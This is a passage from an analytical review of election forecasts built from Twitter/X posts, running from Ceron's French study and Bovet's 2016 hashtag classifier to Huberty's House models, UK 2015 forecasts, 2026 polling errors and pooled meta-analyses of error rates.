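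For the first round of the parliamentary election on 10 June, Ceron and colleagues estimated the shares of many parties from 79,300 posts made in the last week before the vote. The MAE was 2.38 points. Polls from the same week all had lower MAEs, from 0.69 to 1.93. The forecast overestimated the far left and underestimated the far-right National Front. Ceron and colleagues thought that National Front voters might be scarcer online or more reluctant to state their choice in public. They also suggested that some people supported a small left-wing party online but voted for a larger one that could win.

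They then made separate forecasts for 13 cities and compared them with the results in 46 local districts, where the MAE ranged from 2.7 to 8.2 points. Each additional 1,000 posts was associated with an error about a quarter of a point lower, and each additional 10 points of abstention with an error 1.2 points higher. In a model that combined the two, more posts were associated with a lower error only where fewer than about 48% of voters abstained. In districts with more abstention, many of the additional posts presumably came from people who did not vote. The evidence is weaker than 46 independent districts would provide, because districts in the same city shared one forecast and one count of posts.

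An MAE of 2.38 points is among the better results for a Twitter forecast with many parties. But Ceron and colleagues did not report results from a word list, a hashtag rule or a simple count of mentions on the same posts, so readers can't tell how much the human labels contributed. Jungherr and colleagues did compare methods for Germany in 2013, and found that Hopkins and King's method had an MAE of 14.8 points, twice that of counting mentions. The method can estimate the opinions in a set of posts accurately and still predict the vote badly if one party's supporters write most of the posts.

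### Hashtag labels on a larger scale

Hopkins and King's method estimates shares of posts, which is a drawback when one side posts more than the other. Bovet and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using it in 2016. They classified every post, assigned each user to the candidate most of their posts supported, and counted users.

They labelled their training posts with far more hashtags than Joyce and Deng's six. Starting with "#maga", "#imwithher", "#nevertrump" and "#neverhillary", they looked for other hashtags that appeared in the same posts more often than chance would explain. They assigned each new hashtag to the side it was more strongly linked to and repeated the search until the list stopped changing. A person checked every addition and kept only hashtags that expressed an opinion about a candidate or party. This check kept "#voteblue" but excluded "#racist", which often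 appeared with Clinton's hashtags. The procedure found 239 hashtags over the whole campaign.

With the larger list of hashtags, the classifier labelled 81% of test posts correctly, compared with 71% when it learned from the original four. The correlation with the polling average rose from 0.90 to 0.94. However, the test posts contained campaign hashtags, which were also used as the correct labels. People who use such hashtags are probably more partisan and easier to classify than other users. To find out how well the classifier worked for everyone else, people would have to read posts by a random sample of users and judge whom each user supported.

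In the counts Bovet and colleagues published, the level of support depends strongly on what the researcher counts. Their study did not aim to predict the vote. Clinton won about 51.1% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. The table leaves out users the researchers could not assign to either side.

| What is counted | Clinton's share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with one side's hashtags | 23.8% | 27.3 |
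| Users who wrote those posts | 42.2% | 8.9 |
| Users assigned by the classifier, average day | 57.9% | 6.8 |
| Users assigned by the classifier, each counted once over five months | 69.6% | 18.5 |

Using hashtags as a direct measure of support put Trump far ahead, but a classifier trained on the same hashtags put Clinton ahead. Trump's supporters used campaign hashtags more, and posted more often and on more days. Counting each user once over the whole period gives the many people who supported Clinton in only a few posts the same weight as frequent posters. The collection window still affects this count, because a longer window includes more of these occasional users.

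Hashtag labels therefore did much better at following changes in the polls than at measuring the level of support. They were also sensitive to small changes in the list. Using random selections of 90% of the hashtags typically changed the daily shares by 2.7 points, or about 0.5 points on the scale of the polls. That is more than the 0.3-point typical error the researchers reported for their best fit with a 13-day average. Smoothing would remove some of this variation but not a shift that lasted for weeks.

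### The ten-day lead over the polls

Bovet and colleagues tested whether Twitter's 10-day lead over the polling average was useful for prediction. They trained the classifier and fitted its scale and delay using only data up to 1 September, then forecast the polling average seven days ahead until the election.

| Forecast of the polls, seven days ahead | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.40 |
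| Average of earlier polls | 0.83 |
| Straight line through the last three weeks of polls | 1.19 |

This is a stronger test than Joyce and Deng's, because the researchers fixed their settings on one part of the campaign and applied them to another. The Twitter-based predictions did especially well when the polls changed direction, which a straight-line forecast always misses.

Neither baseline is very hard to beat, however. A polling average changes slowly, so an obvious forecast for next week is today's figure, but the researchers did not report how accurate that would have been. The polling average also typically differed from its mean by less than a point, so the movements being forecast were smaller than the usual error of a single poll.

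Part of the 10-day lead comes from the time polls take to conduct and publish, and the New York Times average added to the delay by combining new polls with older ones. The Twitter score may therefore lead public opinion by less than 10 days. Comparing the score with individual polls, dated by when their interviews took place, would show how much of the lead remained.

The score also reflected the enthusiasm of Clinton's supporters more than changes of mind. The daily number of Clinton supporters varied about twice as much as the number of Trump supporters, and Clinton's share mostly rose and fell with the number of her supporters. After the FBI director's announcement on 28 October, Trump's share rose mainly because fewer Clinton supporters were tweeting.

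If 100,000 Trump supporters post every day and the number of Clinton supporters who post rises from 120,000 to 150,000 on the day of a debate, Clinton's share of these users rises from 54.5% to 60% although nobody has switched sides. Polls may partly share this problem, since discouraged supporters can be less willing to answer them. If so, a close match between Twitter and the polls could come from the same error in both.

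Emoticon labels worked well for job approval in 2009, but Bovet and colleagues' emoticon-trained classifier matched the polls poorly in 2016. Emoticons may suit job approval better than a choice between two candidates because approval is closer to simply liking or disliking one person.

### Language models and small hand-labelled samples

A forecaster can instruct a language model to identify which candidate a user supports, a question that emoticons and word lists can't answer directly. ChatGPT-4's success against experts and crowd workers, mentioned earlier, was in labelling individual posts, and accuracy on individual posts puts only an upper limit on the error in the total. When there are two possible labels,

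error in the share ≤ proportion of posts labelled wrongly

A model that labels 90% of posts correctly can still estimate each candidate's share of posts exactly if its errors cancel out. If it mislabels only posts by one candidate's supporters, perhaps because they are more sarcastic, the estimate can be off by 10 percentage points.

This is why political bias matters more than average accuracy. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing the model's labels with human labels separately for tweets by each candidate's supporters.

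A forecaster can also correct the total with a random sample of posts that people have labelled:

corrected share = model's share in all posts + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts, and its labels give candidate A a 60% share. People then read a random 500 of those posts and find 54% support for A, while the model's labels for the same 500 give 61%. The model's figure is 7 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 7 points from the original 60% gives a corrected share of 53%.

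The correction still has a sampling error, which is approximately

standard error = √((proportion of posts on which model and people disagree − gap²) / sample size)

where the gap is the difference between the two shares in the sample. If the model and the readers disagree on 10% of posts, the standard error is √((0.10 − 0.07²) / 500), or 1.4 points. Using the 500 human labels alone would give 2.2 points. To match the corrected estimate without the model, people would have to read about 1,300 posts.

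With a poor model, this correction is less precise than the human sample alone. In a close race, this happens once the model's labels differ from the readers' on more than about a quarter of the posts. The word-list labels in Biswas and colleagues' study differed from human labels on 40% to 50% of posts, although those posts had three possible labels, which makes agreement harder.

This correction doesn't assume that the error rates in the sample also apply to other posts, as the one based on hit rates and false-alarm rates does. But the sample must be drawn at random from the posts being counted, so each collection window needs its own. For a single forecast from the last week of a campaign, 500 labels may be enough. A daily score for the 43 days before the 2016 election would need 21,500 labels for the same precision each day, far more than the 2,000 posts that Joyce and Deng labelled.

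The human labels also have to be good. The Dutch annotators had an average kappa of only 0.34, and their task included separate judgements about tone, sarcasm and voting advice. A forecaster who wants a vote share would do better to ask readers which party the user supports and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Random disagreements between readers make the correction less precise. Shared mistakes are worse because they can make an accurate model's total less accurate. If most readers take a sarcastic post literally, the correction will move the total towards their error.

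## Forecasts tried on new elections: US House 2012, United Kingdom 2015, United States 2020 and 2024

Most of the forecasts described so far were calculated after the vote. Even Bovet and colleagues, who used earlier posts to predict later polls, did so after the 2016 election. A few researchers have tried a harder test, either applying a method from one election to the next or publishing a forecast before polling day.

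### Why the method has to come first

A forecaster who already knows the result can choose among many reasonable versions of a forecast. For example, seven start dates, four sets of keywords and three formulas give 84 versions. If each had an independent 5% chance of landing within a point of the result by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 99% (1 − 0.95⁸⁴). The real chance is lower because forecasts that share most of their posts are far from independent. But the forecaster can benefit without trying all 84, by adjusting the forecast only until the answer looks right.

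Holding back part of the data for testing helps only to a degree, because the held-back posts come from the same campaign, with the same issues and users. Testing on a later election removes that overlap, and publishing the forecast before the vote stops researchers from quietly dropping it if it fails. In *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, Huberty asks forecasters to publish ahead of time, explain how their algorithm works, and name a reasonable baseline. Metaxas and colleagues had made similar demands after their Senate tests, and Huberty set out to meet them.

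### US House of Representatives, 2012

Huberty trained a model on the 2010 House elections and used it to forecast those of November 2012. Huberty released the code in advance and posted forecasts online every day before the vote. A programming error spoiled the last several days of forecasts. Huberty later recalculated them, so the corrected forecasts were not public before the vote.

The model needed no labels for individual posts. A program searched daily for the names of all known Democratic and Republican candidates, starting on 1 September 2010 and again on 12 September 2012, and saved at most 1,500 posts per search. Huberty removed irrelevant posts, such as those about a sportscaster who shared a California candidate's name. That left about 260,000 posts for 313 districts in 2010 and 1.3 million for 369 districts in 2012.

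Huberty then replaced each candidate's name with a party marker and counted the two-word phrases in the posts about each district. With the 2010 election results as labels, Huberty used a combination of standard machine-learning programs to find which phrases were associated with a Democratic or a Republican win. The most influential phrases mostly identified who held the seat, for example "congressman" followed by the Democratic marker. Others concerned issues such as health care reform.

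The baseline was that incumbents win. The table shows how often the model and the baseline picked the right winner.

| Districts | Number | Model | Incumbents win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Democratic seats | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, Republican seats | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012, Democratic seats | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, Republican seats | 189 | 90% | 91% |
| 2012, new seats with no incumbent | 21 | 67% | – |

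For 2010, the model predicted the winner correctly in about 284 of the 313 districts, about 35 more than the baseline's 249. In 2012, leaving out the new seats, it was correct in about 305 of 348, about 10 fewer than the baseline's 315. A forecaster who had seen only the 2010 test would have wrongly expected the model to beat the baseline in 2012.

In Democratic seats the model was almost as accurate in 2012 as in 2010, but the baseline's accuracy rose from 69% to 90%, because 2010 was a very bad year for Democrats and 2012 was an ordinary one for incumbents. A Twitter method that does well in an election with many upsets may therefore do so partly because the baseline is much easier to beat that year.

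Huberty also tested mention counts and a word list on the same posts, but calculated these forecasts after the 2012 election. For mention counts, the formula fitted to 2010 was:

Republican vote = 22.0 + 5.4 × Republican share of mentions + 0.62 × previous Republican vote

In the formula, the votes are percentages and the share of mentions is a fraction. In a district that split evenly last time, the formula forecasts 55.1% for a Republican with 40% of the two candidates' mentions and 56.2% for one with 60%, a difference of about one point. The formula accounted for 71% of the variation in the 2010 vote, compared with 70% when Huberty left out the posts.

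That small gain did not carry over to 2012, when the rule that incumbents win picked more winners than any version of the formula, including the one without posts. The formula probably failed partly because it was fitted to 2010, when voters swung towards the Republicans. It gives Republicans nearly 56% in an evenly split district with equal mentions, which was too high for 2012. This problem is unrelated to Twitter and would affect any formula fitted to a single election.

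Huberty used the word list to score each candidate, dividing the number of positive words by the total number of positive and negative words, and again combined the score with the previous vote. Sentiment alone explained 3% of the variation in the 2010 vote. Adding it to the previous vote raised the share of variation explained from 78% to 79% and made no difference to the 2012 forecast.

All the methods did worst in close races, where a forecast would be most useful. In races where each candidate won between 45% and 55% of the vote, the formula with mention counts correctly predicted 63% of the winners in 2010 and 53% in 2012, the latter only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

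Mention counts can seem to predict American elections well because incumbents attract both posts and votes. In Democratic seats in 2012, the median Democratic candidate had 585 posts and the median Republican had 164. The candidate with more posts is therefore often the incumbent.

In a later review, *Can we vote with our tweet?* (2015), Huberty concluded that every known method based on social media had failed when used to forecast elections before they happened. Huberty blamed social media itself rather than the algorithms, and thought it would probably never give a stable, representative picture of voters.

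### United Kingdom, 2015

Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *140 Characters to Victory?*, dated their forecast 6 May 2015, the day before the United Kingdom voted. Fisher and Lewis-Beck, in *Forecasting the 2015 British General Election*, confirm that it was one of twelve academic forecasts that reached a journal's editors before polling day. The forecast used posts collected over 102 days, from 28 November 2014 to 9 March 2015, so collection ended 59 days before the vote.

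Burnap and colleagues used a program to score the sentiment of posts that mentioned the parties and their leaders, then added up the scores for each party instead of counting favourable posts. One post rated 4 therefore counts as much as four posts rated 1, so a party gains from enthusiastic language as well as from the number of posts.

Prior party support came in when they turned the result into seats. Britain elects one member for each constituency, so a national vote share says little about seats until the forecaster knows where the votes are. Burnap and colleagues used the swing from the 2010 election. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

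share in a constituency = party's 2010 share there + (party's forecast national share − its 2010 national share)

If a party won 40% in a constituency and the forecast puts it 3 points lower nationally, it gets 37% there. The party with the largest share wins the seat.

The next table compares the forecast with the result in Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland, and with the average of the final polls. Fisher and Lewis-Beck converted the polls into seats, also by applying a uniform swing, and used separate polls for Scotland.

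| Party | Vote | Twitter | Polls | Seats won | Twitter | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 38% | 30% | 34% | 331 | 285 | 270 |
| Labour | 31% | 29% | 34% | 232 | 306 | 285 |
| Liberal Democrat | 8% | 5% | 9% | 8 | 21 | 19 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 5% | 9% | 5% | 56 | 9 | 55 |
| Plaid Cymru | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| UK Independence Party (UKIP) | 13% | 24% | 13% | 1 | 5 | 0 |
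| Green | 4% | 2% | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast was a hung parliament with Labour holding the most seats, but the Conservatives won a majority. In vote shares, the MAE works out at about 4.4 points for Twitter and 1.3 for the polls. Repeating the 2010 shares would have missed by about 4.8 points, so the Twitter forecast did slightly better than the last-result baseline. That baseline was easy to beat in this election because the Liberal Democrats lost two thirds of their vote and UKIP's share quadrupled.

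In seats, the Twitter forecast did worse than the baseline of repeating the 2010 result. Its errors add up to 184 seats, compared with 150 for the baseline and 128 for the polls. Its largest error was for Labour, on which it ranked last of the twelve academic forecasts.

Much of that error came from Scotland. The SNP stands only there, and its 5% of the British vote was about half of the Scottish vote. The forecast share of 9% would have meant about 90% of the Scottish vote and every Scottish seat, yet the forecast gave the party only 9 seats. A uniform British swing would produce this contradiction. The SNP had under 2% of the British vote in 2010, so a swing to 9% would add about 7 points in each constituency. That would raise the party from 20% to 27% of the Scottish vote, enough for only a few extra seats. In the forecast, most of the seats the SNP failed to gain stayed with Labour.

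The posts correctly suggested that the SNP and UKIP were rising and the Liberal Democrats falling. Fisher and Lewis-Beck note that the Twitter forecast was the only one of the twelve to overestimate all three changes. UKIP's supporters seem to have been unusually active online, like those of the Pirates and the AfD in Germany, and the forecast gave the party nearly twice its actual vote.

The polls also missed the Conservative victory, showing the two main parties level when the Conservatives won by more than 6 points. All twelve academic forecasts predicted that no party would win a majority, and betting odds in the last week implied only a 6% chance of a Conservative majority. The Twitter forecast was closer than the poll projection on Conservative seats, although its error on the Conservative vote share was twice that of the polls. Seat totals depend mainly on the gap between the two largest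 parties, and the Twitter forecast had the Conservatives one point ahead because it underestimated both parties.

But the polls were within two points for every smaller party, while the Twitter forecast had some of its largest errors there. Averaging the two sets of vote shares gives a mean absolute error of about 2.3 points, worse than the polls alone. A second source helps when its errors offset those of the first, but here both understated the Conservatives.

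Fisher and Lewis-Beck found that forecasts made closer to the election were not systematically better, so the early closing date does not obviously excuse the forecast's error. The three forecasts that came closest on Conservative seats were made two to twelve months before the vote, and none used polls of voting intentions.

Burnap and colleagues stated in the journal version, *140 characters to victory?* (2016), that nobody had previously issued a genuine pre-election forecast from Twitter. Huberty's daily forecasts in 2012 are a counterexample.

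Another British forecast, published before the vote, combined posts with polls. Researchers from the University of Warwick and two partner institutions counted the users who mentioned each party and those who expressed a negative opinion of it, then added these counts and the polls to a model that updated its forecast daily. According to *Computer scientists use Twitter to predict UK general election result* (2015), an announcement from polling day, the model had done better in the Greek election that January than the 31 most recent polls and three exit polls.

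It did not repeat that success. DataIQ's *election result shows how far social monitoring has yet go* reports that on the afternoon of polling day the model's estimate was about 34% for Labour and 33% for the Conservatives. The stated ranges were 31.9% to 36.3% for Labour and 31.1% to 35.5% for the Conservatives, and both parties' results fell outside them. The BBC's average of polls, which Mark Shephard gives as 33% for Labour and 34% for the Conservatives, was one point closer for each party.

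Shephard also looked for online data that would have predicted the right result, and acknowledged that the selection was retrospective and cherry-picked. Such a search can suggest what to try next time, but it does not show whether the same data would have worked in advance.

### United States, 2020

After the election, Caballero (2021), in *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter*, calculated a forecast from sentiment, account data and polls, and compared it with the polls alone. The study used 884,391 posts over 20 days from a public collection of posts containing "#Trump", "#DonaldTrump", "#Biden" or "#JoeBiden" that started on 15 October.

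Caballero used a word list to score each post from −1 to +1. The score was multiplied separately by the post's likes, its reposts and its author's followers, and each product was added up for the day. A post scored 0.5 with 200 likes adds 100 to the day's like-weighted total, and one scored −0.8 with 1,000 likes subtracts 800. This gives more weight to posts that many people saw, but it lets a single popular post outweigh thousands of others.

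Two more measures were the average likes and average reposts on 1,181 posts by the candidates, each divided by the candidate's number of followers. A separate model for each candidate estimated a day's polling average from all five Twitter measures and the previous day's polling average.

| Forecast for 2020 | MAE |
|---|---|
| Polling average | 1.50 |
| Twitter and polls combined | 1.85 |

Both forecasts showed Joe Biden winning. Caballero considered the test inconclusive because the collection period was short. Setting aside four days for the final test and three for choosing among five algorithms left 12 days for the first round of training. A linear model with six inputs has seven numbers to fit, so it had fewer than two days of data for each. It could easily have fitted chance movements rather than real patterns.

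A second problem is that the model learned to predict polls, which more days of data would not have changed. If it had reproduced the polling average perfectly, it would have had the average's error of 1.5 points. To do better, it would have had to differ from the polls in the direction of the result, and its training did not reward that. A model could learn such corrections only from past elections, by comparing polls, posts and votes in each.

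Caballero also describes a forecast by Sabuncu and colleagues, who used about 10 million posts from September to November 2020. They reported an error of 1.52 points and concluded that they had beaten the polls. The polling average Caballero used had an error of 1.5 points, so their conclusion depends on the choice of polls.

### Posts that state a voting intention

*Voting Intentions on Social Media and Political Opinion Polls* (2021) examines only posts in which users stated how they meant to vote in the 2016 US presidential election. The researchers used these posts to improve forecasts of the next day's polls. They worked after the election and did not try to predict its result.

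They started with about 386 million posts, collected from December 2015 until a few days after the vote. They kept only posts in which a word such as "I" or "we" came shortly before "vote", "voted" or "voting". They then removed duplicates, dropped users who had stated an intention more than ten times, and kept at most one such post per user per day.

Two people labelled 1,500 of the remaining posts. Their agreement was much higher than in most of the sentiment studies, at least on two of the three questions:

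| Question | Kappa | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post state a voting intention? | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Is it for or against the candidate? | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Which candidate is it about? | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The researchers removed posts on which the annotators disagreed before training and testing the classifiers, so the F1 scores are for the easier cases. Still, the results suggest that both people and classifiers can answer a concrete question about voting more easily than one about tone.

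Three classifiers then applied the questions in turn to the rest of the collection and identified 48,881 posts that expressed a voting intention. The researchers used these posts to calculate a daily index for each candidate with Gayo-Avello and colleagues' two-candidate formula, so an intention to vote against Clinton counted as support for Trump.

The index often put Trump at around 60%, while his share in the polls stayed just under 50%. He received about 48.9% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, so 60% was 11 points too high and the polls were much closer. The researchers cited Trump's win to suggest that Twitter might have picked up popularity that the polls missed, but his vote share doesn't support this.

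The index also moved far more than the polls, which the researchers took as a sign that it was sensitive to changes in opinion. Chance is a simpler explanation for much of the movement. The 48,881 posts average about 140 a day over the campaign, and a random sample of 140 has a standard error of about 4 points.

To test whether the index helped, the researchers trained three types of model on the previous five days of polls, with and without the index, and compared their errors on the last fifth of the data. The simplest baseline repeated the previous day's figure.

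| Model | MAE, polls only | MAE, polls and index |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's figure | 1.40 | – |
| AdaBoost | 0.712 | 0.709 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| Neural network | 0.730 | 0.728 |

The index clearly improved only gradient boosting, which builds its forecast from many small models that each correct the errors of the ones before. The improvement has little practical value because, even with the index, gradient boosting was less accurate than the other two models were without it. A forecaster who picked the best model would have gained 0.003 points from the posts.

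The daily polls were also a noisy target, because the researchers added up the raw answers from whichever polls covered each day. The number of people choosing Clinton ranged from 95 to 85,245, so some of the daily movement came from which pollsters were surveying at the time. Averaging several days removes much of that movement, which may be why past polls alone cut the error by up to half and the posts added little.

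A language model could probably recognise more of the stated intentions, but the tilt towards Trump would remain if his supporters were more likely to announce their vote. The method may be more useful where polls are scarce. The researchers suggested using it in such states but could not test this because their data lacked state-level locations.

### The polls in 2024 and 2026

All these forecasts use posts from 2020 or earlier. A new forecast based on posts from X has to compete with today's polls. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, a review for the Pew Research Center, Keeter (2026) compared final polling averages for the US midterm elections of November 2026 with nearly complete vote counts. The polls got the direction right, including Democratic gains in both houses of Congress, but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

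*Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), a news report on the first version of Keeter's review, covers 27 races for senator and governor. Democrats beat their polling margin by at least 2 points in 23 of them, and by about 4 points on average. The gaps ranged from less than half a point to about 9 points. These figures use vote counts from 4 November and may have changed slightly since.

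In a race between two main candidates, the error on the margin is roughly twice the MAE used for Twitter forecasts, which averages the errors in each candidate's share. If polls have a Democrat ahead by 50% to 46% and the result is 52% to 44%, the margin is 4 points off but each share is only 2 points off. The average miss of 4 points in 2026 is therefore about 2 points per candidate. According to the same report, that miss was larger than in the 2018 and 2022 midterms and similar to the errors for president and Senate in 2024. A forecast from X for the 2024 election would thus have needed an MAE below about 2 points to beat the polls.

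Individual pollsters varied more. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five national pollsters in the six closest Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed the margin by an average of 2.10 points, or about 1 point per candidate, while Emerson missed it by an average of 7.15 points, or about 3.6 per candidate. Emerson polled only four of the six races, so the two averages do not cover the same contests.

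Polls can still be wrong about who will win. Stevenson's *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) lists the race for governor of Texas and the Senate race in South Carolina, where Democrats won although Republicans led the final polling averages.

Most of the polling errors in 2026 ran in the same direction, so averaging more polls could not remove them. Other kinds of data could help if they showed in advance which way the polls would miss. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) mainly blames the models pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. National polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the House vote, and Morris expected the final margin to be about 14 points.

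Turnout is a weak point for Twitter forecasts too. A post in favour of a candidate doesn't show whether its author is registered, lives in the district or will vote, and none of the forecasts above estimated this. Posts might show which side is more enthusiastic, as in 2016 when fewer Clinton supporters tweeted after the FBI director's announcement. But researchers would need to know how enthusiasm on Twitter had translated into votes in several earlier elections to forecast turnout from this.

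### What it costs to try again

Researchers who want to run such tests now have to pay for the posts. At X's price of half a cent for each post read, and with its monthly limit of 3 million posts, the collections in this section would cost:

| Collection | Posts | Cost | Months at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero, 2020 | 884,391 | $4,422 | 1 |
| Huberty, 2012 | 1.3 million | $6,500 | 1 |
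| Voting intentions, 2016 | 386 million | $1.93 million | 129 |

Access was a problem even when posts were free. Caballero found a collection of 868 million posts about the 2020 election that would have suited the study. Twitter's rules allowed its creators to publish only the posts' identification numbers, so anyone else had to download the text again. At the usual limit of 500,000 posts a month, that would have taken about 145 years. Twitter opened its full archive to academic researchers in January 2021, but Caballero was an undergraduate and did not qualify. Under the current limit, the same download would take 24 years and cost $4.3 million.

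When each post costs money, taking fewer posts from each day is a better way to save than collecting only the last few days. Short windows gave larger errors in Germany and Ireland, and a single news story can skew them. For a party with 20% of the mentions, a random sample of 1,000 posts estimates that day's share with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Sampling at this rate for 102 days, the length of the British window, would cost $510 and reduce the standard error of the average to about 0.1 points. The posts would have to be spread across each day, because the latest 1,000 might all concern the same event.

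Sampling works less well for rare posts. In the 2016 collection, about one post in 7,900 stated a voting intention that the classifiers recognised, so 102,000 random posts would contain about 13. Searching for phrases such as "I will vote" would be far cheaper than buying every post, but it would miss people who stated their intention in other words.

The people who post on Twitter also change. *Voting Intentions on Social Media and Political Opinion Polls* cites Pew surveys in which the share of US adults using Twitter went from 21% in 2016 to 23% in 2021. The mix of users can change even when their total number stays about the same. Any such change since Musk's takeover would shift a forecast even if no voter changed sides, as daily swings in who was posting did in 2016.

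If many of one party's supporters leave X during the collection window, a forecaster could mistake their departure for a loss of support. If they leave between elections, weights learned from the earlier election no longer apply. A forecaster who followed the same users throughout could see whether they had changed their minds or stopped posting.

A forecaster planning such a test would do best to save the posts as they appear and publish the search terms, dates and formula before the vote. A researcher who buys the collection years later will not get the same posts, because some users will have deleted theirs or closed their accounts.

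## What pooled studies show about error, windows and labels

A poor method can look accurate in a single election, so researchers have pooled results from many elections. Most of the figures come from Gayo-Avello's 2013 survey and a 2020 meta-analysis, which averages results from 74 studies. In the meta-analysis, trained classifiers have a smaller average error than word lists. Neither review can isolate the effect of the collection window or of hand labels, because the studies they pool differ in many other ways.

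### Twitter forecasts against the last result

Gayo-Avello compared published forecasts with the last-result baseline. The 2012 draft covered six contests, and the final version added two French ones. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Contest | Window | Last result | Post counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2008, seven states | 5 months | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
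| Germany 2009, original forecast | 38 days | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| Germany 2009, repeated by Jungherr and colleagues | 3 to 46 days | 3.75 | 1.51 to 3.34 | – |
| US Senate 2010, six races | 1 week | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland 2011 | 18 days | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore 2011 | 5 weeks | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch senate 2011 | 1 week | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| French president 2012, run-off | 9 days | 4.70 | – | 3.26 |
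| French parliament 2012, first round | 1 week | 4.68 | – | 2.38 |

Post counts beat the baseline in three of six contests, and sentiment beat it in five. But the Irish figure of 3.67 measures error against polls rather than the election result, and the Dutch figures don't really compare counts with sentiment either. Only the two American contests remain as evidence that sentiment does better than counting, and the counts did very badly in both.

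The Singapore forecast used posts by 13,000 politically engaged users. The researchers thought Twitter gave a reasonable indication of the national result but failed at the local level.

Beating a baseline that repeats the last election's result does not always show that a Twitter forecast is good. In the French run-off, guessing a tie would have missed by 1.6 points, half the error of the Twitter forecast. In the seven American states, guessing 50% for Obama everywhere would have missed by about 3 points on average, so the last-result baseline was a weak forecast there.

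Gayo-Avello counted 16 attempts to predict elections and judged about half of them successful. He considered this close to chance, because most of the contests had only two candidates or parties with a real chance of winning. Even if the 16 attempts had been independent, with eight successes the method's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. They were not independent, since several used the same method in the same week. Success also meant picking the winner in some cases and coming close to the vote shares in others.

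In the 2012 draft, Gayo-Avello recommended that researchers stop using post counts. In the published version, he instead suggested testing them in as many elections as possible to see whether they could consistently beat the baseline. Sanders and van den Bosch later tried this in five Dutch elections and got uneven results.

### No rule for choosing the window

The longest collection window in Gayo-Avello's survey is three years, in a study by Livne and colleagues. The study is a special case because it used posts by about 700 US candidates, not by voters. Adding those posts to other information, such as each candidate's party, raised the share of correctly predicted races only from 81.5% to 83.8%.

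The table shows no clear relation between window length and error. In Germany and Singapore, forecasters counted posts for just over five weeks. The German error was 56% smaller than the baseline's, and the Singaporean error was 56% larger. With windows of about a week, post counts had nearly twice the baseline's error in the US Senate races, while sentiment forecasts in France had smaller errors than the baseline.

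The window may still matter, because the contests also differed in their parties, users and methods, and any of these could hide its effect. The German replication is more informative because Jungherr and colleagues changed only the dates. The error more than doubled. To pool such results, a reviewer could calculate how much the error changes within each election when the window changes, then average those changes. But apart from the samples in the Irish study, Gayo-Avello had only one election with several windows for the same posts.

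He concluded that researchers needed convincing criteria for choosing a window and, until then, should consult the older literature on election forecasting. He saw no reason to think that counts were more sensitive to the dates than sentiment was. The Irish results are roughly consistent with this. Using only the last three days instead of all 18 raised the error by 3.6 points for mention share and 2.3 points for positive share.

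### Failures that nobody published

Researchers are more likely to publish a successful forecast than a failed one, which Gayo-Avello called the "file drawer" effect. He thought it led readers to expect success and made negative results harder to publish, because the burden of proof falls on critics.

If successes are w times as likely to reach print as failures, the success rate among all attempts is

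true success rate = published successes / (published successes + w × published failures)

With eight published successes and eight published failures, the success rate is 50% if w is 1, 33% if w is 2, and 25% if w is 3. Nobody knows w for Twitter forecasts because there is no list of the abandoned ones.

The bias also lowers the average published error. Suppose a method's errors are spread evenly between 1 and 9 points, for an average of 5. If forecasts that miss by more than 6 points go unpublished, the published average is 3.5.

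Critics partly offset this bias by publishing failures on purpose. In Gayo-Avello's table, post counts lost to the baseline in three contests, and he was an author of the studies behind two of those losses. Without those studies, counts would have beaten the baseline in three of the four remaining contests.

Some reviewers add further bias when they choose which studies to include. Alvi and colleagues took papers from the first three pages of search results and prioritised the most cited. If successful forecasts attract more citations, this selection favours them.

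### The 2020 meta-analysis

*Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020) found that forecasts from social media were on average less accurate than established survey research. It compared word lists, machine-learned sentiment and "structural features".

They explained these categories in an earlier analysis of 45 studies, *Social Media and Electoral Predictions* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2019). Structural features describe how users interact with candidates and parties. The simplest are counts of mentions, followers, likes and reposts. Others measure an account's position in the network. PageRank, for example, gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts link to it.

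The next table gives the 2020 averages. R², or explained variance, is the proportion (from 0 to 1) of the variation in the results that a forecast accounts for.

| Method | MAE | Number of estimates | R² | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 6.43 | 30 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Machine-learned sentiment | 3.64 | 74 | 0.41 | 51 |
| Structural features | 5.04 | 103 | 0.62 | 114 |
| Word list and structural features | 4.83 | 5 | 0.61 | 22 |
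| Machine-learned sentiment and structural features | 2.14 | 20 | 0.82 | 4 |

Machine-learned sentiment gives a mean absolute error (MAE) 2.8 points lower than word lists do, and combining it with structural features gives the lowest error. However, word lists have a higher R² than machine-learned sentiment. The combination has the highest R², but that figure is an average of only four estimates.

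Individual forecasts vary widely around these averages. The published table labels one column as standard deviations, but the values look like standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, because they shrink as the number of estimates grows. If so, individual forecasts in each group have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a forecaster who trains a classifier can't count on an error near 3.64.

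If the column does contain standard errors, the gap of 2.8 points between word lists and machine learning has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. This assumes that all the estimates are independent, but many studies supplied several. A standard correction is

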